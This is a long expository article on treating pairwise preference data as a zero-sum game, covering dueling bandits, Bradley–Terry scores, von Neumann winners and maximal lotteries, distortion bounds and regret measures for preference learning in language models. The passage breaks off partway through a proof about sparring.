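# Learning from pairwise preferences as a zero-sum game: dueling bandits, preference matrices and Nash equilibria

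## Pairwise comparisons and the game they define

Learning from pairwise preferences means finding out which of several options people like best when the only data are choices between two of them. Typically, a person asks a chatbot a question, sees two answers side by side and clicks on the better one. The click doesn't show whether the losing answer was nearly as good or useless, and it gives no information about a third answer. Developers of language models collect such clicks in bulk, partly because comparisons are often easier to gather than numerical ratings and more reliable, a point that *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats from work on several widely used training methods. Arena, a public website, ranks language models using votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Chess results and wine tastings also take the form of pairwise comparisons.

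There are two main ways to interpret pairwise comparisons. One gives each option a score and ranks the options by score. The other keeps the full table of which option beats which and treats it as the payoff table of a two-player game. This game has a solution even when the preferences form a cycle, though the solution may be a random choice among several options.

### Duels and the preference matrix

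Suppose there are K items to compare. They could be answers, search rankings or whole language models. A duel is one noisy comparison of two items, and it reveals only the winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, score a duel +1 if the first item wins and −1 if the second does, and they write P(i,j) for the average score of item i against item j. If i wins with probability p, then

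P(i,j) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A 70% win rate gives a margin of 0.4, an even match gives 0, and a certain win gives 1. The preference matrix is the K-by-K table of these margins.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers one answer to the other. A probability of 70% could mean that seven people in ten always prefer the first answer, or that each person prefers it 70% of the time. The preference matrix is the same in both cases. The standard model, described by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, assumes that the probabilities are constant over time and that each duel is independent of earlier ones. A tie can count as half a point for each side, which on average is the same as choosing the winner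 by coin toss.

If item i beats item j with probability p, then j beats i with probability 1 − p. Since 2(1 − p) − 1 = −(2p − 1), we have P(j,i) = −P(i,j), so j loses by the same margin that i wins by. A matrix with this property is skew-symmetric. Its diagonal is zero, because an item is evenly matched with itself, and the entries above the diagonal determine the rest.

In a small example that illustrates most of the theory, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time.

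| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every item loses to something, so "the best item" has no obvious meaning here.

Cycles like this can arise in a group even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) relies on it and assumes that no individual has cyclic preferences. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) doubt that assumption and cite psychological research on how people make decisions.

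The percentages in the A–B–C example are possible only if some individual judges are inconsistent, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different criteria. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every judge had a fixed ranking, the three win rates would add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%.

### Scores, and why they cannot form a circle

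The usual way to model comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Each item i has a positive strength π(i), and it beats j with probability π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). If s(i) is the logarithm of the strength, the same formula reads

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))),

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chess players know a close relative as the Elo rating, and Arena uses Bradley–Terry to turn its votes into a leaderboard. It also underlies much of the training of language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives a single answer a single score, to people's comparisons, and then train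 the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

Scores cannot produce a circle, and the proof takes two lines:

- Under the formula, i beats j more than half the time exactly when s(i) > s(j).
- A circle would therefore need s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which would make s(A) larger than itself.

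Nothing in this depends on the logistic curve. Any model in which the higher score is the favourite has the same limitation.

Bradley–Terry also requires more than the absence of cycles. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition, which they call the product rule: for any three items, a cycle must be as probable in one direction as in the other. The example breaks this rule, because the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336, while the chance of the reverse cycle is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. The rule can also fail when there is no cycle. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the model implies that X beats Z about 69% of the time. If X actually beat Z 55% of the time, the order X, Y, Z would still hold, but no set of scores could produce all three probabilities.

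One can still fit scores to the A–B–C data. When every pair meets equally often, the fit depends only on each item's total number of wins. C wins 60% of its duels overall, while A and B each win 45%. The fitted scores therefore rank C first, with A and B tied, and predict that C beats each of the others 60% of the time. A system trained to maximise the score would always offer C, even though C actually loses to B 60% of the time.

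Scores can still be useful. A thousand items need a thousand scores but form 499,500 pairs, and a model that shares information across pairs can learn from far fewer comparisons. The error that scores introduce depends on how far real preferences depart from what scores can represent.

### The game

Suppose two players use the preference matrix as the payoff table of a game. The row player picks an item i, the column player simultaneously picks an item j, and the column player pays the row player P(i,j). If P(i,j) is negative, the row player pays the column player instead. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. With the A–B–C matrix, it is a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors.

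An opponent who always picks C can exploit a player who always picks A, so it helps to be unpredictable. A player can do this with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the items from which the player draws one each time. If the row player uses the distribution w and the column player uses u, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of w(i) × P(i,j) × u(j) over all pairs (i,j). A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent. Some single item is always a best reply, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of its items' payoffs.

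A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the starting point of *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has one. The theorem also gives the game a value, which is the average payoff the row player can secure against any opponent and the most the column player can be forced to concede. A preference game has value zero because skew-symmetry puts the two players in identical positions. Dudík and colleagues called an equilibrium strategy of this game a *von Neumann winner*, meaning a random choice of item that beats or ties every item on average.

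For the example, the strategy that picks A with probability 1/6, B with 1/2 and C with 1/3 does the job. Its average margins are:

- against A: 1/2 × (−0.4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0
- against B: 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/3 × (−0.2) = 0.067 − 0.067 = 0
- against C: 1/6 × (−0.6) + 1/2 × 0.2 = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0

In a three-way circle, each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, which here is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. B gets half the weight, despite winning only 45% of its duels overall, because it is the only item that beats C, and C is a heavy favourite over A.

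Most strategies are not equilibria, and the duality gap measures how far off they are. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) defines it as the sum of what the two players would gain if each switched to a best reply against the other's current strategy. In symbols, for strategies w and u,

gap(w,u) = (best payoff any item gets against u) − (worst payoff w gets against any item).

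The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. If the matrix entries lie between −1 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 2. A gap of at most ε means that neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

If both players use the uniform strategy, which picks each item a third of the time, the expected payoff is zero by symmetry. Against a uniform opponent, A averages (0.4 − 0.6)/3 = −0.067, B averages (−0.4 + 0.2)/3 = −0.067, and C averages (0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133. The best reply is C, which would beat the uniform strategy about 57% of the time. Each player could gain 0.133 by switching to C, so the duality gap is 2 × 0.133, or about 0.27. The gap is larger if both players always pick the same item, at 0.4 for C, 0.8 for B and 1.2 for A.

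When a single learning algorithm chooses both answers, it acts as both players. It picks one answer as the row player and another as the column player, then learns which one the person prefers. The person supplies the payoffs and is not a player. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, treat this as a game with a central controller. This setup is convenient because the controller always knows both choices, whereas a firm setting prices against a rival may not see the rival's price. The game's symmetry also helps, since Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner playing against its own current strategy can replace two separate learners.

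The second player mostly serves to define a standard. A strategy is good if no opponent, however well informed about the preferences, could find something that people would choose over it more than half the time. For a language model, the items are the possible answers to a prompt, and the mixed strategy is the model's distribution over those answers. Munos and colleagues set up the game this way, with win probabilities as payoffs. The two players' payoffs add up to one instead of zero, and rescaling them to margins gives the zero-sum version.

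### Dueling bandits

In practice, the learner has to discover the entries of the preference matrix by running duels. Each duel shows two items to a real person, who might have preferred an item that wasn't shown.

The name "bandit" comes from the "one-armed bandit", the casino slot machine. In the classical multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler facing several machines pulls one arm at a time and sees how much it pays, but not what the others would have paid. In a preference game the learner gets even less information, because it sees only a noisy win or loss for the pair it played, not the margin. Close matches therefore take more duels to settle. By Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such estimates, 17 duels between C and A are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that the better item leads, while B and C, with their 60–40 split, need 150.

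Yue, Broder and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). In each round, a learner chooses two of K items, possibly the same one twice, and sees which wins. It tries to find the best item without showing people too many poor ones. The paper measures failure by regret, roughly the total margin by which the best item would have beaten the ones shown. Its main example is a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network, which has to find which of its K built-in ranking methods suits that company.

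Search was a natural place for the idea to start because clicks are a poor measure of relevance. Users tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant (Yue and Joachims, 2009, *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*), so a raw click count partly measures position. Interleaving avoids this problem by merging two rankings into one list. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe a version modelled on two captains picking teams for a friendly match. The rankings take turns adding their highest result that isn't yet on the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. The user sees an ordinary page of results, and the ranking that contributed more of the clicked results wins the duel. The experimenters discard ties. In Radlinski and Craswell's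 tests on a commercial search engine, 50,000 page views with interleaving were about as reliable for detecting very small differences in quality as 5,000 queries graded by trained judges.

In 2009, Yue and colleagues ruled out cycles by assuming that the items have a true order from best to worst. They also assumed that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i's margin over k is at least as large as either i's margin over j or j's margin over k. Bradley–Terry satisfies both assumptions, and the A–B–C example violates the first. *Beat the Mean Bandit* later estimated a matrix from interleaving experiments with six ranking methods and relaxed the assumption about margins. Dudík and colleagues then dropped every assumption except skew-symmetry, so they needed the game to define what a learner should look for.

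Whether the game is also the right guide for learning from people is only partly a mathematical question. Researchers can prove what its equilibrium guarantees and how many duels a learner needs to get close to it. But they have to collect comparisons to measure how often human preferences form cycles, and run experiments to test whether training on the game produces better systems than training on scores.

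## Theorems on the equilibrium as a definition of the best choice

A definition of the best choice should always yield a result, and if one item beats all the others, the result should be that item. The equilibrium of the preference game meets both requirements. The proofs are short and assume only that one item's win is another's loss.

### Existence and uniqueness

When a mixed strategy w plays against itself, its expected payoff is the sum of w(i) × P(i,j) × w(j) over all pairs. The term for (i,j) cancels the term for (j,i), and the diagonal terms are zero, so every strategy ties with itself.

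This proves that the game's value is zero. With a positive value, the row player would have a strategy that wins on average against every opponent, including one that uses the same strategy. Swapping the players rules out a negative value. By the minimax theorem, some strategy w therefore earns at least zero against every item j:

w(1)P(1,j) + w(2)P(2,j) + … + w(K)P(K,j) ≥ 0.

Such a strategy is a von Neumann winner, so Dudík and colleagues conclude that every preference matrix has one. If the matrix is known, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds one efficiently.

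Suppose next that some item c is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other item more than half the time. Then always choosing c is the only von Neumann winner. Any other strategy puts some weight on items that lose to c, so it loses to c on average.

If no two items tie, the converse also holds, so an equilibrium that always picks the same item must pick one that beats every other item. An equilibrium can't mix exactly two items, because the better of the two would beat the mixture. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, for language models, the equilibrium without ties gives a single response when a Condorcet winner exists and otherwise spreads its probability over at least three responses.

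### Why the number of items is odd

A unique von Neumann winner always uses an odd number of items, so it cannot use exactly two. The reason involves determinants. Transposing a matrix leaves its determinant unchanged, while flipping the sign of every entry of an n-by-n matrix multiplies the determinant by (−1)^n. For a skew-symmetric matrix P, these two operations give the same result. When n is odd, the determinant of P therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. P is then singular, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Pv = 0.

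Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, uses this in a proof by contradiction that starts by assuming the only von Neumann winner used an even number of items.

- Set aside one of those items, k. The others form a singular matrix of odd size, so one can shift their weights slightly in some direction without changing the strategy's payoff against any of them.
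- The payoff against k may change. If it gets worse, shift the weights the opposite way.
- The strategy strictly beats every item outside the mixture (this follows from uniqueness), so a small enough shift does no harm there.

After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the result is a second von Neumann winner, which contradicts the assumption.

A four-item game with a unique equilibrium must therefore leave at least one item unused. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (Lu and Kijima, 2025) illustrates this with a four-way version of rock-paper-scissors. Item 1 beats 2 and 3, item 2 beats 3 and 4, item 3 beats 4, and item 4 beats 1. Items 2 and 3 have the same results against items 1 and 4, but 2 beats 3, so there is never a reason to play 3.

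The unused item isn't always so obviously inferior. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, imagine 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals, here called W, X, Y and Z. The delegates' rankings, from best to worst, are:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 20 | X, W, Y, Z |
| 45 | Y, W, Z, X |
| 10 | Z, X, Y, W |

W beats X by 70 votes to 30, X beats Y by 55 to 45, and Y beats W by 55 to 45. The unique equilibrium gives W and X probability 1/6 each and Y probability 2/3. A fourth option, Z, gets probability zero even though it beats X by 55 to 45, because it loses to both W and Y by 90 to 10.

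Ties can make the equilibrium non-unique, and then the odd-number rule no longer applies. Efron's dice are four dice arranged in a circle, each of which beats the next one with probability 2/3. The second and fourth dice tie. Lu and Kijima cite a result that the equilibria form a line segment. One end is an even mixture of the second and fourth dice, and the other is a mixture of the first three with weights 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Every equilibrium between them uses all four dice.

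Brandl also calculates how often the equilibrium of a random game uses exactly a given set of items. He assumes that the equilibrium is almost surely unique, and that reversing all results between any group of items and the rest leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tossing a fair coin for each pair meets both conditions. Every odd-sized set of the n items then has probability 2^−(n−1). The equilibrium is a single item 75% of the time with three items, but only about 2% of the time with ten, when it uses five items on average. Real preferences have much more structure than coin tosses, so these figures are only a baseline.

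### Borda, Copeland and duplicate items

Voting theory has other ways to pick a winner from pairwise results. The Borda winner is the item most likely to beat an opponent drawn at random. The Copeland winner is the item that beats the most opponents, however narrowly. In the A–B–C example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%. C is the Borda winner and also has the highest fitted Bradley–Terry score. Under the Copeland rule all three items tie, since each beats one other, while the equilibrium gives B half the probability.

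Borda matters most for language models, because reward models approximate it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in Borda order. At that fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The proof assumes that the win rates are known exactly and that each answer can receive any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks two answers in the wrong order even though every judge agrees on which is better.

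Unlike the equilibrium, the Borda rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first. The Borda rule gives a colour one point each time someone ranks another colour below it, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green, which nobody ranks first, is removed, blue beats red by three to two.

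Duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose we add copies of B to the A–B–C example. Each copy ties with B and has the same win rates as B against A and C.

| Rule | Original items | One extra copy of B | Two extra copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | C, with 60% | A and C tie, with 53% | A, with 57.5% |
| Copeland | three-way tie | A | A |
| Equilibrium | A 1/6, B 1/2, C 1/3 | A 1/6, all Bs 1/2, C 1/3 | A 1/6, all Bs 1/2, C 1/3 |

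A does well against B and C does badly, so each copy of B adds an easy opponent for A and a hard one for C. The equilibrium only has to win at least half the time against each possible opponent, so a copy of an opponent adds no new requirement. The copies of B together have probability one half, which can be divided among them in any way.

Language models produce many paraphrases, so the result of a rule that counts copies depends partly on how someone collected the candidate answers. Paraphrases are rarely exact copies, though, and Halpern and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily close near-copy can change the equilibrium. For example, suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the equilibrium always picks A. If we add a paraphrase of B that beats A 50.1% of the time and loses to B 50.1% of the time, the three answers form a cycle with equal margins. The equilibrium then gives each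 answer a probability of one third, so the probability of picking some version of B rises from zero to two thirds. The guarantee against opponents is still stable, because always picking A loses to the new answer by a margin of only 0.002 and so remains very close to an equilibrium.

### Maximal lotteries and the axioms behind them

Germain Kreweras proposed the same solution in 1965, decades before dueling bandits, in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984, under the name *maximal lotteries*. Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, which turns the A–B–C example into ordinary rock-paper-scissors and gives each item a probability of one third. Fishburn allowed various transformations of the margins, including cubing them, which would give A about 3%, B 75% and C 22%.

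A theorem in Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, singles out the untransformed margins, using two requirements:

- *Population-consistency:* if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.
- *Composition-consistency:* if several options are variants of each other, in the sense that every voter ranks them next to each other, the number of variants shouldn't affect the probability of any other option. The variants should divide their share in the way the rule would if they were the only options.

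Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins in the combined group are a weighted average of the margins in the two groups. Therefore, if no option beats a lottery in either group, none beats it in the combined group. Cubed margins don't average this way, and a rule that uses them can violate population-consistency when there are four or more options.

No rule that picks winners without assigning probabilities can meet both requirements, and maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does. The original theorem described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove it for a finite number of voters and spell out the background assumptions. Each voter has a strict ranking, and there are infinitely many potential options. If a rule accepts two lotteries, it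 also accepts any mixture of them. In addition:

- Copying the whole electorate changes nothing.
- With one voter and two options, the rule doesn't insist on the option the voter likes less.
- A lottery that remains the only choice however small a certain group becomes relative to the rest is still acceptable once that group leaves.
- When several lotteries tie, adding some single voter can break the tie.

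Most of these conditions are mild, and the paper tests them by removing them one at a time. Without the tie-breaking condition, for example, a rule could accept every lottery and still meet both requirements. The theorem also needs the infinite supply of options. If the number of options is fixed at five or more, some rules that meet all the conditions also accept lotteries that aren't maximal. It remains open whether the theorem needs the condition about copying the electorate.

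The theorem does not cover the A–B–C percentages, because no group of voters with fixed rankings could produce them. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries still satisfy both requirements when individual preferences are cyclic, but the uniqueness proof covers only rankings.

A second argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow required a collective ranking to put x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and to order x and y based only on how individuals compare those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies both requirements. In their paper on budget proposals, Brandl and Brandt avoid this result by allowing mixtures of options and dropping the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive. The only rule that then meets Arrow's two requirements and treats everyone equally compares mixtures by their average majority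 margins, and its top choice is a maximal lottery.

This argument depends on the assumption that a person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first is more likely to produce the option that person ranks higher. Many people would reject this assumption. It implies that a delegate who ranks the proposals W, X, Y, Z must be indifferent between getting Y for certain and a coin toss between W and Z, even if Z would be a disaster and Y is nearly as good as W. If people instead evaluate lotteries by expected utility, the result no longer holds for general preferences. Equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are then compatible only when each person divides the options into two classes, good and bad, and the resulting rule is approval voting.

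### How much average satisfaction the equilibrium guarantees

Giving each person a utility for each item puts strength of preference back into the model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility a rule can lose by using only comparisons. A rule's *distortion* is the highest average utility any choice could achieve, divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

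The theorems assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons tends to infinity, and that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model. Someone with utilities u and v for two items picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u − v)). The constant β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The population as a whole need not fit a Bradley–Terry model, and its preferences can form cycles.

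Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact proof of the bound for the equilibrium. Let f(d) be the margin by which a person favours an item that is better by d, and let m = f(1) be the largest possible margin. Between 0 and 1, the curve f starts with slope β/2 and flattens out, so it lies below the line (β/2)d and above the line m·d. Treating positive and negative differences separately gives, for all utilities u and v,

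f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − m·v.

Now compare the equilibrium with the item that has the highest average utility. The equilibrium doesn't lose to that item, so the average of the left-hand side over people and draws is at least zero. The right-hand side must then average at least zero as well:

(β/2) × (average utility of the equilibrium) ≥ m × (highest average utility).

The distortion is therefore at most (β/2)/m, where m = (1 − e^−β)/(1 + e^−β).

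| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Guaranteed share of the highest average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently. When choices are noisy, a slight preference produces a win rate near 50% and a strong one produces a win rate well above it, so win rates give some information about the strength of preferences. The classical theory assumes perfectly consistent choices, which lack this information, and there distortion must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of items, even for randomised rules.

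Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule has a better worst case than the equilibrium if each person contributes one comparison. For large β, the equilibrium's distortion is about β/2, while Borda's is at least about β. The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to a reference model, as developers usually require. The equilibrium method keeps its bound, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in β.

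A bound of this kind still allows the equilibrium to choose a much worse answer. Let β be 5, and suppose 70% of people value answer X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 30% value Y at 1 and X at 0. X wins about 51.4% of the duels, so the equilibrium always gives X. This yields an average utility of 0.14, while always giving Y would yield 0.30. The equilibrium therefore achieves about 47% of the best average utility, which satisfies the 39% guarantee.

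Collecting more duels wouldn't show which answer has the higher average utility, because populations that differ on this can produce identical win rates. Asking each person more questions might help, since Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences under some structural assumptions.

### Majorities, shares and chance

The X–Y example also illustrates the most common complaint about the equilibrium, that a bare majority takes everything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, that answer gets all the probability, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. They propose that an answer's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also propose limiting how much probability a group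 can win for its favourite by misreporting its preferences, with the limit depending on the group's size. Neither Borda nor maximal lotteries satisfy even weak versions of these axioms.

*Random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, satisfies both. But no method can compute it from pairwise data, because populations with different favourites can have the same preference matrix. For example, every pair is evenly matched if half the population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, and also if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the matrix and choose a mixture close to them.

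If everyone faces the same lottery, proportional shares help the minority but give fewer people, on average, the answer they prefer. If opinion is split 60–40, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of people. A 60–40 mixture satisfies each member of the majority 60% of the time and each member of the minority 40% of the time, which averages 52%.

A system that has information about its users can do better by giving different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that achieves the same worst-case distortion bound within every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups take longer to learn about. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons, average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08,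 compared with 1.28 for a single equilibrium lottery. The method doesn't help a minority that the system can't identify.

*Preference matching* instead aims for a model whose output frequencies reproduce people's win rates. If people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, the model should produce the two in a ratio of 7 to 3. A mixture w can do this for every pair only if the probability that i beats j equals w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the mixture's weights as strengths. No mixture can do this in the A–B–C example. When Bradley–Terry holds, the equilibrium uses only the strongest items, so the two targets coincide only if all the items tie.

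An item's equilibrium weight can even fall when the item becomes more popular. Suppose C's win rate against A rises from 80% to 90%, with everything else unchanged. C's weight then falls from 33% to 29%, while B's rises from 50% to 57%. An opponent playing C is now more dangerous to A, and B beats C, so a strategy that must not lose needs more of B. The weights make sense as a defence against opponents, but they don't measure how many people support each answer.

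People may also object to randomising at all. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but find it more reasonable for a group that repeatedly chooses where to meet. They add that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery randomised over fewer than four on average. The weights can also represent shares of something divisible. In the budget example, mixing the proposals gives 25% of the money to education and 30% to health, without a random draw. A chatbot's answer to one person usually can't be divided this way, and two people who ask the same question may reasonably expect the same answer.

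Axioms can show which of these wishes are incompatible. With two options, population-consistency and composition-consistency together force a rule to follow the majority, so no rule can satisfy both and also split 60–40 when voters do. Random dictatorship violates composition-consistency because it divides probability among variants using only the voters who rank one of them first. How serious this is depends on what the answers are for. For a question of taste, giving some probability to minority views may matter more than treating variants consistently. For a question of fact, neither rule is designed to find the correct answer, since both count preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

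## Regret bounds for dueling bandits

A learner that starts without the preference matrix has to run duels to find the equilibrium, and many of the early duels show people poor items. Regret is the total loss from these choices, and its most important property is how it grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret is proportional to √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if it is proportional to T, the average never improves. The achievable rate depends on the standard of comparison, the preference matrix, and who chooses the second item.

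### Regret against a Condorcet winner

Suppose that item c is a Condorcet winner and that the learner shows items a and b. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe three ways to score the round, based on c's margins over the two items:

- *Average regret* is ½[P(c,a) + P(c,b)].
- *Strong regret* is the larger of P(c,a) and P(c,b).
- *Weak regret* is the smaller of the two.

The A–B–C example, with margins of 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, has no Condorcet winner, so all three are undefined. If C instead wins 60% of its duels with B, it beats both A and B, and the scores are as follows.

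| Items shown | Average | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C and A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weak regret suits a service whose users take the item they prefer, since a poor second option then does little harm. Average and strong regret reach zero only when the learner compares c with itself, which gives it no new information. Strong regret is at most twice average regret, so the two grow at the same rate.

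The names vary between papers. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, call the average version "strong" regret, and they mainly count rounds instead of margins. In their count, a round adds one to weak regret if neither item is c, and one to strong regret unless both are c.

### Fixed-comparator and best-response regret

Dudík and colleagues needed a measure that works without a Condorcet winner. Fixed-comparator regret compares the learner with whichever single item would have done best over the whole run:

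max over i of the sum over t of ½[P(i,a_t) + P(i,b_t)],

where a_t and b_t are the items shown in round t. In the original A–B–C example, a duel between A and B adds 0.2 to A's total, because A ties with itself and beats B by 0.4. It also adds 0.2 to C's total and subtracts 0.2 from B's. After one such round the regret is 0.2. After many rounds it is the highest of the three totals.

A learner's regret can be higher against another item than against the Condorcet winner, c. Suppose c beats X 51% of the time and an item Y beats X 90% of the time. A learner that always shows X against itself has a regret of 0.02 per round against c, but 0.8 per round against Y. Dudík and colleagues note that regret against c and the highest regret against any item agree up to constant factors under the assumptions of the original dueling-bandits paper, which rule out such cases.

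Best-response regret lets the comparator change every round. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, define it as

the sum over t of max over i of ½ × expected value of [P(i,a_t) + P(i,b_t)],

where the expectation is over the learner's random choice of items. The comparator knows the learner's strategy for the round, but not which items it will draw. If the learner draws both items uniformly in the A–B–C example, the best reply is C, and the round costs 0.133. If it draws both from the equilibrium, the round costs nothing. When both items come from the same strategy, the cost is exactly half the duality gap.

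The expectation is essential because a comparator that could see the items first could beat every possible pair in the example. Even against B and C, the hardest pair to beat, B has an average margin of 0.1. Every learner would then lose at least 0.1 per round, including one that played the equilibrium.

Best-response regret is the more demanding measure. In each round the best reply does at least as well as any fixed item or mixture, so its total over all rounds is at least as large (Saha and Krishnamurthy's Fact 1). Their Fact 2 accounts for randomness in the draws, which matters because Dudík and colleagues score the items actually shown. With probability at least 1 − δ, fixed-comparator regret is at most best-response regret plus √(T log(K/δ)).

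Low fixed-comparator regret does not imply low best-response regret. Suppose a learner shows A against itself once, B against itself three times and C against itself twice, then repeats these six rounds indefinitely. These are the equilibrium proportions, so each item's total margin over the six rounds is zero, and so is the fixed-comparator regret. But the best reply to A wins by 0.6, the best reply to B by 0.4 and the best reply to C by 0.2, so best-response regret grows by 2.2 every six rounds.

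### Sparring

A simple way to get low fixed-comparator regret is to have two ordinary bandit algorithms play each other. One chooses the first item and the other chooses the second. After the duel, the algorithm that chose the winning item receives a payoff of +1 and the other receives −1. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this method, called *sparring*, in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014). They presented it as a heuristic that did extremely well in their experiments, though they could not yet explain its performance with a proof.

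Each algorithm faces an opponent that is also learning, so an item's average payoff can change from round to round. Sparring therefore needs algorithms that work for any sequence of payoffs, even one an adversary picks. Exp3, the standard example, estimates each item's total payoff and chooses items with higher estimates more often. It observes a payoff only for the item it chose, so it divides that payoff by the probability of having chosen the item. A payoff from an item it picks 10% of the time counts tenfold, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when it observes no payoff for that item.

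The proof that sparring works takes only a few lines. Call the algorithms row and column, and compare both with some item i.

- Row earns P(a_t,b_t) on average in round t and would have earned P(i,b_t) by playing i. Its regret against i is the sum of P(i,b_t) − P(a_t,b_t).
- Column earns P(b_t,a_t) and would have earned P(i,a_t). Its regret against i is the sum of P(i,a_t) − P(b_t,a_t).
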